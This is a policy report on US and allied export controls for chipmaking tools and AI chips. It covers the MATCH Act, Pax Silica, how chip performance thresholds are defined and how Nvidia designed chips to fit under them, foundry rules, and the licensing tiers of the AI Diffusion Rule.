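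Countries can set up parallel control lists quickly, but the lists make a weak cartel. Two countries can list the same machine while one refuses every license application and the other grants most. No published agreement obliges the three governments to consult before one licenses a sale that another has refused. In the game, this slows detection, which makes selling worthwhile.

### The foreign direct product rule as a substitute for consent

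The United States can also use the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over the foreign machine itself. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two versions of the rule for chipmaking tools, one based on the destination and one based on the customer.

Take a South Korean company that sells a deposition machine to a chip factory in Shanghai. Its lawyers would work through these steps:

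1. Check whether the machine fits a technical description on BIS's list of chipmaking equipment. If it does not, these two versions do not apply.
2. Look for an American link. It is enough that the machine was designed with listed American technology or software, that the plant that built it relies on major equipment derived from such technology, or that the machine contains a part from such a plant. The last test catches the most, because nearly every modern machine contains a chip and BIS presumes that at least one American tool was used to make any chip.
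3. Ask where the machine is going. The destination version applies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it is going to Macau or to a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The customer version applies if a party to the deal is one of the companies on the Entity List that BIS has marked for their role in advanced chipmaking.
4. Check the exemptions. The destination version exempts sales from listed allies, Japan and the Netherlands among them, and from any country with equivalent controls. It does not exempt a seller whose parent company is Chinese.
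5. If no exemption applies, ask BIS for a licence. Under the customer version, BIS generally decides case by case if an uncontrolled foreign machine does the same job.

South Korea was not on the list of exempt allies, so this company needs an American licence unless its government adopts equivalent controls. This penalty for not joining lowers r, because a company that sells without a licence risks fines and the loss of American parts and software.

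BIS said it exempted the listed allies because they belong to the multilateral regimes and have the legal authority to control key tools. Critics in Congress object that having this authority does not mean the allies use it.

The rule has no force without American inputs that are hard to replace. ASML, for example, could not easily do without the light sources it gets from Cymer, its subsidiary in California. A company with fewer American parts and no American customers has much less to lose. Each use of the rule also gives foreign companies a reason to design out American parts. CoCom's members resented Washington's similar claim to control re-exports.

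### The Match Act

The MATCH Act would replace the exemption for allies with a deadline for aligning their controls with America's. Supporters, including the Washington advocacy group FDD Action in its endorsement *the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), say it would close the gap between American and allied controls on chipmaking tools. The original bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, would have barred DUV immersion machines from all of China and named five Chinese companies whose factories would be refused almost all chipmaking tools.

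The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), before the Foreign Affairs Committee in April, sets out the procedure in the most detail. Within 90 days of enactment, officials would identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality close to the market leader's. They would also list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Diplomats would ask each allied supplier to control exports of the equipment to all of China, to refuse by default anything going to the listed factories, and to require licences for servicing there. After 120 days they would report to Congress on progress and any further incentives the allies might need.

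By day 240, officials would either certify that every ally had matched the American controls or name those that had not. A single waiver of up to 60 days would be available if an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps. After that, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to the named countries' machines. It could do so by restricting American components or by claiming authority over machines with any American content. American rules usually cover a foreign product only if its American content exceeds a minimum share, often 25% by value.

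The House text follows the logic of the game quite closely. The United States could lift its controls once an ally matched them, and would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own, including through lenient licensing. The countrywide control would exempt factories in China that companies from other countries already own. This exemption would presumably cover Samsung and SK Hynix, making it effectively a side payment to South Korea.

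The five-year expiry date fits less well. If everyone knows when a game ends, nobody has a reason to refuse in the last period, and the same reasoning then applies to the period before it. The problem is milder in practice because Congress could renew the act, but an ally that expects it to lapse might wait.

The Senate version gave allies 150 days, plus a conditional extension of up to 90, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). In early December 2026, the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress had not published the final text. Eastland reports that the final text keeps a negotiation period followed by extraterritorial controls, and that companies will need American permission to service restricted tools, whereas an earlier version banned servicing outright. How much this softens the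 bill depends on how BIS reviews licence applications. The Senate version also relied on licences, but with a policy of denying them, which is close to a ban.

The administration's position is unclear. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* says officials gave technical feedback on the bill without endorsing it.

### Dutch objections and the replies

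IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's extraterritorial reach "unacceptable" and wants to decide on licences itself, case by case. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing in November that he aimed to stop the bill from passing. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replies that the two countries share a security interest. But two governments can share an interest and still value it very differently, so this does not settle who should decide on licences.

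American toolmakers argue that the controls are unfair because Washington restricted them first, assuming the allies would follow, while their competitors in allied countries kept selling to China. If allied companies can fill the orders, the American controls cost American companies money and deny China little. The House text addresses this complaint in a clause providing that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls stricter in effect than the allies' own.

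The cost to ASML would be large. Estimates of China's share of its 2025 sales are 27% (CSIS), 29.1% (Zhang) and 33% (IO+), though the highest may count only machines. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be almost €5 billion. Chinese service revenue is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's estimate probably includes lost machine sales.

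Dassen also argues that restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines, which would shorten the period in which denial is possible. Moolenaar answers that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. That would make ASML's Chinese revenue temporary and protecting it worth less than it appears. CSIS opposes the bill, but its own account gives Moolenaar's argument some support. In December 2025 China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment at home, although Chinese companies meet only about 1% of the country's need for lithography machines.

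A servicing ban might not work. Lithography machines need constant calibration and new parts. Some estimates say that Chinese factories' tools would stop working in under a year without outside help, while others say that output quality would suffer after 12–18 months. But ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and ChinaTalk expects those engineers to stay and do the same work for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs new light sources, which come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and the bill leaves it unclear whether those companies could still deliver them. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply substitutes.

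CSIS adds that the controls could worsen the shortage of memory chips, because the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend on ASML's equipment. It also doubts that BIS could negotiate the details, since experienced staff have left and the bureau has cut back its contact with foreign governments. A 240-day deadline is short for a bureau in that condition, and the allies face the penalty even if the talks fail because BIS lacks negotiators.

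The most damaging complaint is that the United States let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, in return for a quarter of the proceeds, while asking the Dutch to give up sales. In the game, this is defection by the country that claims to value denial most, and it gives allies who see it less reason to keep refusing to sell. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China, and the AI Overwatch Act would temporarily bar sales of the next generation. Passing that bill with the Match Act would give the United States a better answer to the Dutch than passing the Match Act alone.

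Allies also fear Chinese retaliation, which lowers s for whichever country Beijing targets. A promise to share the losses would help offset this, but the House text doesn't contain one.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a grouping for secure supply chains in chips, minerals and energy. It offers allies more inducement than pressure. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign, according to KBS World's *تحالف سلاسل التوريد للذكاء الاصطناعي يُؤكد على تعزيز التعاون*. It joined in June 2026, while its trade minister was visiting Washington to lobby against the Match Act, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

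Pax Silica is a looser grouping than OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, though *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart of a new US-led* (Singal, 2026) reports that some analysts compare the two. OPEC's members set production targets, while Pax Silica has no published control list, no notice of refusals and no rule against undercutting. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads it, said in June that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

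On 15 November 2026, ten members moved somewhat closer to a control regime by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It defines a technology as sensitive if "hostile actors" could gain a real military or intelligence edge by stealing, smuggling or buying it, or use it to put unfair economic pressure on the signatories. The declaration does not name China (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). The signatories affirm cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so each member keeps its own (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). None of the five proposed working groups specifically covers export licensing, though the ones on supply chains and security could take it up.

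Membership also matches the supply chain poorly. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands was not among the first ten. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands was expected to sign the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. When India joined in February, Taiwan, home of TSMC, was taking part but had not signed the founding declaration. Meanwhile Australia and Singapore, both signatories, agreed to or promoted AI cooperation with Beijing within days, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*.

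Pax Silica could still matter as a source of side payments. Members hope for investment, minerals and access to American technology, and one project, Pax Pass, is meant to speed their cargo through Panama. These benefits would support a cartel only if members lost them for selling what the others refuse to sell, and the published terms include no such penalty.

### Proposals for a standing regime

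Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Under its plan, member countries would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting them, partly through export controls on chips. Judging by the game, the plan is right to combine rewards with the threat of exclusion. But its benefits are aimed mainly at countries that lack AI, while the members most tempted to sell are those that make the tools and chips. To hold the suppliers together, the plan would also have to compensate the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea for lost sales.

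Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025) proposes making a country's access to advanced chips depend on how it regulates AI. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would certify national rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Suppliers would lose fewer sales because buyers could qualify, and inspectors might notice a forbidden shipment sooner. But a government that wanted a sale could still defect by pressing the agency to certify a doubtful buyer. If China refused inspection, the suppliers would have the same incentives to defect as before.

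The non-proliferation section of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is mainly about terrorists and other rogue actors. It proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, secure model weights against theft and require safeguards in AI systems. Suppliers can easily keep refusing to sell to rogue actors, because these buyers would buy few chips, so r is small, and nearly every government, including China's, gains from denying them. This reasoning does not apply to a ban on sales to China, where r is billions of dollars a year. However, a regime that began by denying chips to rogue actors could give suppliers the shared records and the habit of consulting each other that a stricter regime would need.

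### Could the companies form a cartel themselves?

A handful of companies could in principle agree, without governments, not to supply Chinese buyers. They have little reason to, because most of the security benefit goes to the public while shareholders bear all of the lost revenue. In the game, a company that valued denial at 1 would get 10 from refusing to sell and 55 from selling.

Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors with market power jointly refuse to deal. A good motive does not make such a refusal legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety, and in 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused work to win higher pay for defending the poor.

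American law does give exporters some room to cooperate. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts export associations that do not restrain trade within the United States or harm a domestic competitor's exports, and a 1982 law limits how far the Sherman Act applies to foreign trade. A pact that covered only Chinese customers might qualify, but it would be a risky test case, and the exemption would not apply in other countries. The EU can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited agreement, and China's own antimonopoly law forbids joint boycotts. Even cooperation on safety can raise these problems, as Shin-Shin Hua and Belfield argued in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), a study of joint work by AI developers under EU law.

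Companies face much less antitrust risk when a government orders them to refuse sales, because each is obeying the law rather than acting on an agreement with competitors. The US government can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against American antitrust claims. A company that refuses customers on its own is usually within its rights in the United States, although a dominant one may have to justify the refusal in the EU. ASML could therefore withhold EUV machines alone, but it has no commercial reason to give up those sales unless the Dutch government requires it to.

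## Defining which chips need a licence

A company that sells processors to a Chinese customer has to know in advance whether the sale needs a licence. The term "advanced AI chip" is too vague to settle that, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the controlled chips in entry 3A090 of its control list, using two numbers that a seller can work out from a specification sheet.

### Total processing performance and performance density

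Total processing performance (TPP) measures arithmetic speed. National Law Review describes it as twice the chip's peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length of the operation:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Chipmakers count it as two operations in their advertised speeds, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same TPP for both. If the results differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one. The calculation excludes advertised speeds that depend on skipping zeros.

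Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

The present thresholds date from October 2023. A data-centre chip is in the upper tier, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these tests:

- TPP of at least 4,800
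- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92

It is in the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it misses the upper tier but meets one of these:

- TPP of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2

Chips made for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Sellers can send some controlled chips, mainly lower-tier and gaming chips, to China without an ordinary licence if they notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer (Mondaq, *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V*, 2024).

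Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its 826 mm² die gives a density of 6.0, so it meets both upper-tier tests. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.4 on an 814 mm² die. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of the same size. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9, so it meets neither lower-tier test, falling 32 TPP points short of the first.

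The density test stops sellers from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Without it, a designer could use the H100's technology to make a 246 mm² chip with a TPP just under 4,800, and a buyer could replace one H100 with three or four of them. The smaller chip would still have a density of 19.4, so the test covers it. The test doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, but a buyer would need about ten of those to match an H100, along with the wiring to connect them.

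### Chips built to fit the rules

BIS started with different limits in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The second condition made sense because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly send each other results and have to wait if the links are slow.

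But a chip had to exceed both limits, so Nvidia only had to get under one. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100, whose links ran at 900 GB/s, and called the result the H800. Both kept the originals' full TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
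|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

The slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software that sent data between chips while the chips were still calculating. By then BIS had already changed the rule because it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train models nearly as well as those inside them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

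The October 2023 rule replaced the link speed test with one based on performance density (National Law Review, 2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of weaker chips that sellers had to notify BIS about before selling. This lower tier was meant to catch future chips like the A800.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the H100's die with most of its arithmetic units switched off, leaving it with 15% of the H100's TPP. The unused units still count towards the chip's area, so the H20 has a low performance density even though it is made with the same advanced process. The rules no longer tested link speed, so Nvidia could restore the full 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

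### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a model. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token the chip has to read the weights from memory but does only two arithmetic operations per weight.

A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For a single user, the chip must read all the weights to generate each token. The H20 can do this about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is faster. The H20's arithmetic units could handle more than 2,000 tokens a second, so they are idle most of the time.

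A chip that serves many users at once reads each weight once and applies it to all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. At peak speeds, and ignoring the memory that conversations take up, the H100 becomes faster than the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users and is nearly seven times as fast with several hundred. Training is similar to serving many users, so the H20 was a poor chip for training but a useful one for running models, a difference that TPP alone could not capture.

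BIS closed this gap by letter in April 2025. Nvidia told investors it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. A letter is quick, but it binds only the company that receives it, and other sellers can't look up the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) first published a limit on a processor's memory bandwidth in January 2026. The limit affects how BIS reviews a licence application, not whether a chip needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, and applies a presumption of denial above either figure. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify for case-by-case review. National Law Review puts the MI325X's TPP at 20,919, which is 81 below the limit. Officials seem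 to have set these limits to fit chips already on sale, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia designed chips to fit the earlier limits.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

Export limits on finished processors don't affect those that Huawei designs and has made in China. Those processors still need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from South Korean and American companies. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that US controls on AI hardware had focused on logic chips until BIS added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

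The test for memory resembles performance density. A seller divides the memory's bandwidth in GB/s by the area of the stack or its package in square millimetres, and anything above 2 needs a licence for China. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², which gives more than 7. Memory for a gaming card delivers perhaps 64 GB/s from a package of 168 mm², which gives about 0.4. This wide gap means the limit covers every stack in use on AI chips but not ordinary memory. Sellers also have little room to offer a cut-down version, because a stack slow enough to pass would be of little use in an AI chip.

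The control initially had two weaknesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave sellers until 31 December to comply, so Chinese buyers had four weeks to stock up. The control also did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, because BIS treats the combined product as a processor. Chinese buyers could therefore legally get 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory with each H20 until BIS restricted that chip in April 2025.

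### Foundries and the chips they make for others

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it. The foundry needs a licence if the chip exceeds the TPP limits, but it works from the customer's design and may not know how fast the finished product will be.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as suspicious. It also put 13 Chinese entities that develop AI chips on the Entity List. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the limits on total processing performance (TPP). A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Contracts could forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and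 it is hard to judge performance from the file.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, despite the US ban on supplying Huawei. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying the company, and BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

The rule that BIS issued that month reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that a logic chip is an upper-tier data-centre chip if it uses the "16/14 nanometer node" or a newer process, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out. The foundry always knows which process it used, so a customer can't lie about this. The original rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

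1. The designer is on a BIS list of approved designers or counts as an authorised one, and declares the chip's performance. Approved designers include Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and let the foundry report on them to BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and declares that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
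3. A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same declaration.

The transistor count is estimated by multiplying the die's area by the typical transistor density of the manufacturing process, without opening the design file. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion.

The presumption only classified the chip. The requirement to get a licence for shipments worldwide came from a paragraph of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. This left it unclear what a foundry had to do if a Chinese designer asked for delivery to a country such as Malaysia. In August 2026 Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that the foundry rule was still in force (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

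The November 2026 rule settled the point and added restrictions. According to National Law Review (2026), the second and third routes no longer work if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in another country on three US lists of sensitive destinations, or in one of the five countries that the rule added. A foundry also needs a licence for an upper-tier chip, wherever the chip is going, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. A Chinese company can no longer get round the controls by setting up a design office in Singapore, because the foundry has to check both the office and its parent.

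### The cost of a badly placed threshold

A threshold set too low restricts harmless products, and the November rule is the clearest case so far. The 16 and 14 nanometre processes are about ten years old, and chips made with them go into phones, televisions and cars. Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor, for example, has 19 billion transistors. Until November, the foundry or an approved packaging company could avoid the licence requirement for such a chip by declaring its transistor count, but now the chip needs a licence because Xiaomi is Chinese.

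The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers get licences, which will mostly limit Chinese designers to the 28 and 40 nanometre processes. TSMC also paused some shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked them, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Some of this delay may be temporary, but Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot become authorised, so they have to wait for BIS to approve them individually. Authorised designers must apply for approval by 31 December 2026 and then keep their status for 180 days, which gives BIS until about the end of June 2027 to decide. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging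 companies may also lose business.

A threshold set too high allows the sale of chips that can do most of what the restricted chips can, as happened with the A800 and H800 for about a year. A limit on individual chips also can't cap a buyer's total computing power, because a buyer with enough money and electricity can use seven H20s in place of one H100. This requires more servers and power, so the limit mainly makes computing more expensive rather than preventing it.

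The effect of a fixed threshold changes as chips improve. When the H20 came out, it had 15% of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, and it now has about 4% of the B300's 54,000. The gap therefore widens between what China can buy freely and what American developers use. The threshold also starts to cover more ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, had a TPP of about 5,300, above the limit of 4,800, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China with about 4,700. Eventually the threshold falls below what the buyer can make at home. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000, about five times the H20's, so refusing China a chip at the 4,800 limit now matters only because Huawei can't make enough of its own.

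The relationship between TPP and useful performance also changes from one chip generation to the next. The B300 has a 50% higher TPP than its predecessor, the B200, because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. The two chips are about equally fast at 8 bits, so a developer that trains in 8 bits gains little from the difference.

BIS has scheduled increases for one limit. The January 2025 foundry rule raises the transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Whether the TPP limit should also rise depends on the aim of the controls. If the aim is to preserve a lead, the limit can rise with the best American chips, because the gap stays the same. If it is to keep China's military from doing particular calculations, such as those for weapons design, the limit should stay where it is, because the computing those calculations need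 doesn't grow as chips get faster.

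## Choosing the terms of a licence

Once a chip is over the threshold, the licensing office has to decide who may buy it, how many they may buy and on what conditions. Since January 2025, the United States has tried or debated most of the options, sometimes several for the same chip.

### What a licensing office can choose from

Suppose a chip sale is worth b to the licensing country if the buyer is harmless, but does harm h if the chips end up in a use the control is meant to prevent. If the licensing office puts the probability of such a use at p, approving the sale is worth (1 − p)b − ph on average, so the office should approve when p is below b/(b + h). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the break-even risk is 10%.

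Under a presumption of denial, the office refuses a licence unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. This suits a group of buyers whose risk is nearly always far above the break-even point, because investigating each one would take time and rarely change the decision. The policy is also predictable and hard to weaken by lobbying over individual sales, but it blocks some harmless sales.

Case-by-case review makes more sense when some buyers are above the break-even risk and others below it. The office can attach conditions that reduce p, such as inspections of the buyer's data centre, or that reduce h, such as a limit on chip speed. But it needs staff who can check what applicants declare, and its discretion leaves room for political pressure.

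An office can also pre-approve a company, investigating it once and then letting it buy repeatedly. One thorough check then covers many sales, and the company has a reason to follow the rules because it could lose every later purchase if one shipment is diverted. However, the company's owners and customers can change after the check.

Quotas cap the total number of chips sold, because a hundred sales that each look harmless can add up to enough chips to train a leading model. The cap also limits the damage if the office has underestimated p. Setting quotas by country saves the work of judging each buyer, but it treats careful and careless buyers in the same country alike.

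A payment to the state makes a sale more attractive to the government without making the chips safer. If the payment equals b and the government counts it as an extra gain, the break-even risk in the example doubles to 20%. The case for charging is that the public gets part of the profit from a sale the government would have allowed anyway. A charge may also reduce the quantity sold by raising the price.

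Having the legislature also review a licence helps if the executive overvalues the sale, for instance because it wants a trade deal with the buyer's government. But legislative review is slow, and legislators have few engineers to advise them.

### The tiers and quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 attached presumptions, quotas and pre-approval to its worldwide licence duty for advanced chips. The treatment of an application depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sorts the countries into three tiers:

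- Tier 1: the United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy without limit for use there, after promising in writing not to pass the chips on to outsiders.
- Tier 2: all remaining countries, such as India, Israel, Poland and Singapore. BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its quota, and refuse after that.
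- Tier 3: Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia. BIS would presume denial.

The rule set its quotas in TPP, according to the copy of its text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Each tier 2 country could receive a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. Each H100 counts for 15,832 TPP, so the quota was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds this to 50,000. A government could double its quota by agreeing to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

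| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Tier 2 country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Tier 2 country with a government agreement | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Company with national authorisation, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

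A quota set in TPP allows fewer chips as chips get faster. The quota of 790 million TPP would have covered about 14,600 of Nvidia's B300s or 21,900 of the older B200s. Since the two chips are about equally fast at 8-bit arithmetic, a country that trained models in 8 bits would have got 50% more computing by choosing B200s.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the country's quota. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities and hospitals. The annual limit of 1,700 H100s applied to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company couldn't multiply it by setting up subsidiaries. Thirty front companies with no visible connection could still have bought 51,000 a year between them. Sellers had to notify BIS before a shipment equivalent to about 200 H100s. These notices might have exposed such a scheme, but BIS would not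 have vetted the buyers first.

### Authorised companies under the Diffusion Rule

Large buyers could apply to become a "validated end user" so that they no longer needed a licence for each purchase. A universal authorisation let companies based in tier 1 build data centres in most of the world. An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s had to keep at least half of them in the United States. It could put no more than 250,000 in countries outside tier 1, and no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries.

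A national authorisation covered one country at a time and was open to any company based outside tier 3. Its quota grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country quota stayed fixed. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company's chips stopped counting towards the host country's quota once BIS had authorised the company. Three authorised companies could therefore have installed about 960,000 H100s in a country with a quota of 50,000. In practice the country quota limited only the buyers that BIS had not vetted, so serious buyers had a strong reason to apply.

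To pass the vetting, applicants had to have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of tier 3 countries, and to stop depending on advanced chips from companies based there. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, an American security standard for government cloud services, and they had to report their chip inventories twice a year. Applicants for a national authorisation also had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips were still in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers.

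### Objections, and why BIS never enforced the rule

The European Commission objected at once, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in tier 1. A German company could buy freely for a data centre in Germany but faced limits for one in Poland, although the two countries share a single market. The quotas also did not depend on a country's size, so Luxembourg and India had the same one.

Nvidia and Microsoft warned that tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This argument was weak for 2025, when Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for China, but stronger for the longer term. BIS declined to set quotas in advance for the years after 2027, so a government planning data centres for the next decade couldn't be sure what its quota would be.

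The Trump administration, which took office a week after BIS released the rule, mainly attacked its complexity. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement. The criticism has some merit, since a data-centre company had to work out its tier, its parent's tier, two kinds of quota and two kinds of authorisation. But much of the complexity came from the exceptions that let trusted buyers avoid the quotas, and a simpler rule would have had to be looser or harsher.

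Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The department did not repeal the rule, which remained law for 18 months while companies had only the press release as assurance that they could ignore it. BIS sent a rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The withdrawn rule's entry in the government's regulatory agenda had described a partial repeal and a "more streamlined framework".

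In May 2026, GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release's promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the tiers and, as Katten notes, the authorisation programme for data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as a return to the earlier country-based licence requirements. According to Legal 500, BIS chose case-by-case review for data centres that serve Chinese companies. BIS never enforced the quotas, so nobody knows whether they would have pushed buyers towards vetting or other suppliers.

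### The H20 ban and its reversal

Sales to China took a different course, from unrestricted sales to a near-ban and then to licences with a price attached. The April 2025 letter requiring a licence for the H20 stopped Nvidia's sales of the chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then lobbied President Trump to reopen the market. He argued, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025), that China has about half of the world's AI researchers, and that if they build on American chips, American technology will become the global standard.

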